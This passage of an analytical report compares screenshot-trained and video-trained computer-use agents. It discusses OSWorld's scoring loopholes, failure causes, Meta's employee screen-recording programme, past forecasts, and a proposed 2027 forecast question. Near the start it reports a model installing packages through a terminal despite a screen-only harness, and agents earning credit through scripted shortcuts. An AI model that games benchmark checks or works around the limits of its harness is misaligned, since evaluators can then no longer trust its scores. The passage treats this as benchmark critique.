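The harness can affect a score as much as the model does. Dong and colleagues write that the same model can look competent with one harness and helpless with another, because the two allow different observations and actions. Even a harness labeled "screen-only" may not prevent a model from running code. Epoch AI found Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for handling spreadsheets, presumably by typing into a terminal window, although its harness had no tool for running code.

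The fault that most affects this dispute is that agents get credit for shortcuts. By Epoch AI's count, an agent can complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks with only a terminal, and can replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. A lead on those tasks may reflect programming skill. Some checks are also lax. One task asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, but the checker accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a search for such loopholes before release. In one example, the task asks for the shortest walking route, and a checker that looked only at the stops would accept a driving route.

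Finally, a total score doesn't show why an agent failed. Of the 122 failures that Dong and colleagues judged genuine, 39.3% came from poor checking or ignored feedback, 35.2% from planning, and only 13.9% from carrying out an action, such as clicking in the wrong place. Better mouse control would therefore fix few of these failures, which seems to favour the screenshot approach. However, the most common specific failure, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. A model trained on millions of hours of actions and their consequences might notice sooner. The two AI reviewers agreed only moderately on causes, so testers should publish their recordings and let others classify the failures.

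### What companies do with their money

Deployments are less clear evidence than tests, but a company's spending can reflect what it has learned from unpublished experiments. In the table below, an outcome expected if one approach works better counts as evidence against the other.

| Deployment | If the screenshot bet is right | If the video bet is right | Weak evidence if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid product built on a video-trained model | It remains a niche tool, for example for finishing repetitive CAD steps | Customers keep paying and use it across many programs | a general model does the planning behind it |
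| A leading laboratory adds screen video to pretraining | It reports little benefit or drops the video | It reports a controlled gain, and rivals copy it | the video mainly serves another purpose, such as robotics |
| Large purchases or recording of employees' screen activity | Laboratories buy modest amounts for particular programs | They buy continuous recordings by the million hours | the data consists of documents or occasional screenshots |

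Standard Intelligence appears to have no paid product yet. A laboratory may already have added screen video to pretraining without announcing it. There is a documented case of employees' screens being recorded.

In April 2026, Meta told its American staff that it would record how they used their work computers. Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) reports that the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a set list of programs and websites. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta said it was doing this because its models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

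Employees couldn't opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared they were training their replacements. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month it suspended the whole programme because the entire company could see sensitive data (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta said participation would be optional if it returned.

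Nobody outside Meta can say whether the recordings improved a model. Business Standard reports that Meta hasn't explained how it used them, and Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found in late October that accounts conflict on whether any model was trained on the recordings.

Meta's stated reason deserves weight because the company makes one of the better screenshot agents. It suggests that general models don't pick up all the small skills of computer use from text and a few examples, contrary to Anthropic's early hope. But the programme collected the kind of data used to train screenshot agents, so it is poor evidence for video-trained models. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes the pictures as occasional snapshots, and the software logged every input, so Meta didn't need an inverse dynamics model to guess the actions. Recordings can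 also help without any training. Liao's team turned 350 recorded demonstrations into written instructions that several existing agents could follow.

A large employer could nevertheless collect a lot of data this way. Recording 10,000 people for five hours a day over 40 working days would produce two million hours, 50 times what Standard Intelligence used to train its labelling model. These numbers are illustrative, since Meta hasn't published its own. The backlash shows that collecting such data causes problems beyond the expense of wages, which makes public video more attractive. Employee recordings would still be most useful for private office work, which public video rarely shows.

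The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that OpenAI has taken a different route, asking contractors through the data company Handshake AI to upload real files from their past and current jobs. Such files can make practice tasks more realistic, but they don't record how people use a mouse.

Changes in laboratories' spending on training data would also be informative. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a browser or Excel. He objects that people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. If laboratories cut spending on these environments and bought continuous recordings instead, that would suggest their own experiments had favoured video. Cutting spending on both would suggest that models had begun to learn new software on the job.

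### How earlier forecasts fared

Published forecasts have predicted computer-use scores fairly accurately. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, up from Operator's 38%. In late July, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% on the repaired version of the benchmark using only the screen. *Checking in on AI-2027* concludes that the prediction came true in September, a few weeks late.

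That verdict depends on treating the original and repaired versions of OSWorld as interchangeable, which they aren't. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) points out that the predicted date, "mid-2025", is ambiguous, and that a tracker claiming 100% accuracy for the scenario had counted predictions that were obvious, very general or already true at publication.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, estimates that measurable AI progress of all kinds ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. It also judges that the scenario was right to say computer-use agents would struggle to get widespread usage. On the available evidence, that prediction has been more accurate than the one about the benchmark.

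An AI Digest survey asked people to forecast the best OSWorld score by the end of 2025. The best score at the time was 24.5%, and the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The higher figure matches the score of Simular's Agent S3, which made ten attempts at each task. The median forecast was therefore too low by about six points or almost 13, depending on which systems count.

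The correction mattered even more on the prediction market Manifold. Its question on the same outcome, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, resolved to the range from 70% to 80%. The earlier figure would have put it in the range below, which traders gave a 7% chance. On Metaculus' question of the same name (2024), the median of 11 forecasters in June 2025 was 72.3%. This was almost exactly right, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 62.9% to 82.3%, so some of the accuracy was luck.

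Many of the survey's lower forecasts were based on the idea that OSWorld needed visual skills that language models lacked. But according to Epoch AI, agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. The forecasters who expected fast progress may have been right about the score partly because the test required less use of the screen than people assumed. None of these questions covered how the winning system had learned, so their outcomes don't favour one approach over the other.

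Patel's forecast was about useful work rather than a score. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he doubted that reliable computer-use agents would be readily available within a year. He gave three reasons: long tasks slow down learning, there is no large pretraining corpus of computer use, and even simple-looking ideas take a long time to get right. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager.

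His one-year doubt was justified. When OSWorld 2.0 came out a year later, the best agent finished only about a fifth of its long tasks, and best scores have roughly doubled since. It is too early to judge the 2028 date. His point about the missing corpus is the premise of Standard Intelligence's work, but screenshot agents have improved a great deal without anyone announcing such a corpus, so its absence looks like less of an obstacle than he expected.

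### A question for the end of 2027

A better forecast question would name the approach as well as the score:

*By 31 December 2027, will a video-trained action model complete at least 60% of a fixed set of desktop tasks in an independent test?*

It needs rules that close off the faults described above.

- The model must not start from a language model or a vision-language model, most of its training data must be video, and no other model may plan for it during the test.
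- The tester publishes a list of at least 150 OSWorld-Verified tasks before any run, leaving out live websites, known faults and tasks that an agent could largely script. Epoch AI's percentages suggest that about 160 would remain.
- The tester changes the names, values and layout in each task, so that a model can't rely on having practised the public version.
- Only strict scores count, averaged over three complete runs, with one attempt per task and no human help or saved checkpoints.
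- Each attempt may take up to 30 minutes. The developer may supply the harness but must publish it, and the tester runs a leading screenshot agent on the same machines.
- The tester releases full recordings, has people check a sample of both passes and failures, and gives no credit for results obtained through a terminal, a script or a direct edit to a file.
- If no qualifying test takes place by the deadline, the answer is no.

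The last rule makes a "no" ambiguous, because the developer might have run out of money or chosen to build something else. It still seems better than cancelling the question, since a company with a strong model would have strong reasons to submit it. With 150 tasks, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about eight points, so a result of 57% would resolve the question but would be only weak evidence against the approach.

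To see how far an answer should change someone's mind, suppose they give the video bet a 10% chance of being right. Suppose they also think a "yes" has a 40% chance if the bet is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. All these figures are illustrative. A "yes" is then four times as likely if the video bet is right, and the odds change as follows:

new odds = old odds × 4 = (0.10 / 0.90) × 4 ≈ 0.44

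Odds of 0.44 correspond to a probability of 0.44 / 1.44, or about 31%. The person should take the bet much more seriously but still think it is probably wrong. A "no" has a 60% chance if the bet is right and a 90% chance if it is wrong, so it would lower the 10% only to about 7%.

Most deployments should change the estimate less. If a programme like Meta's is 1.2 times as likely if the video bet is right as if it is wrong, it raises an estimate of 10% to about 12%. A second result as strong as the "yes" would raise 31% to 64%, but only if it were independent of the first. If one model passed the desktop test in March and a CAD test in April, both results would partly reflect the same training run, so the second should count for less.
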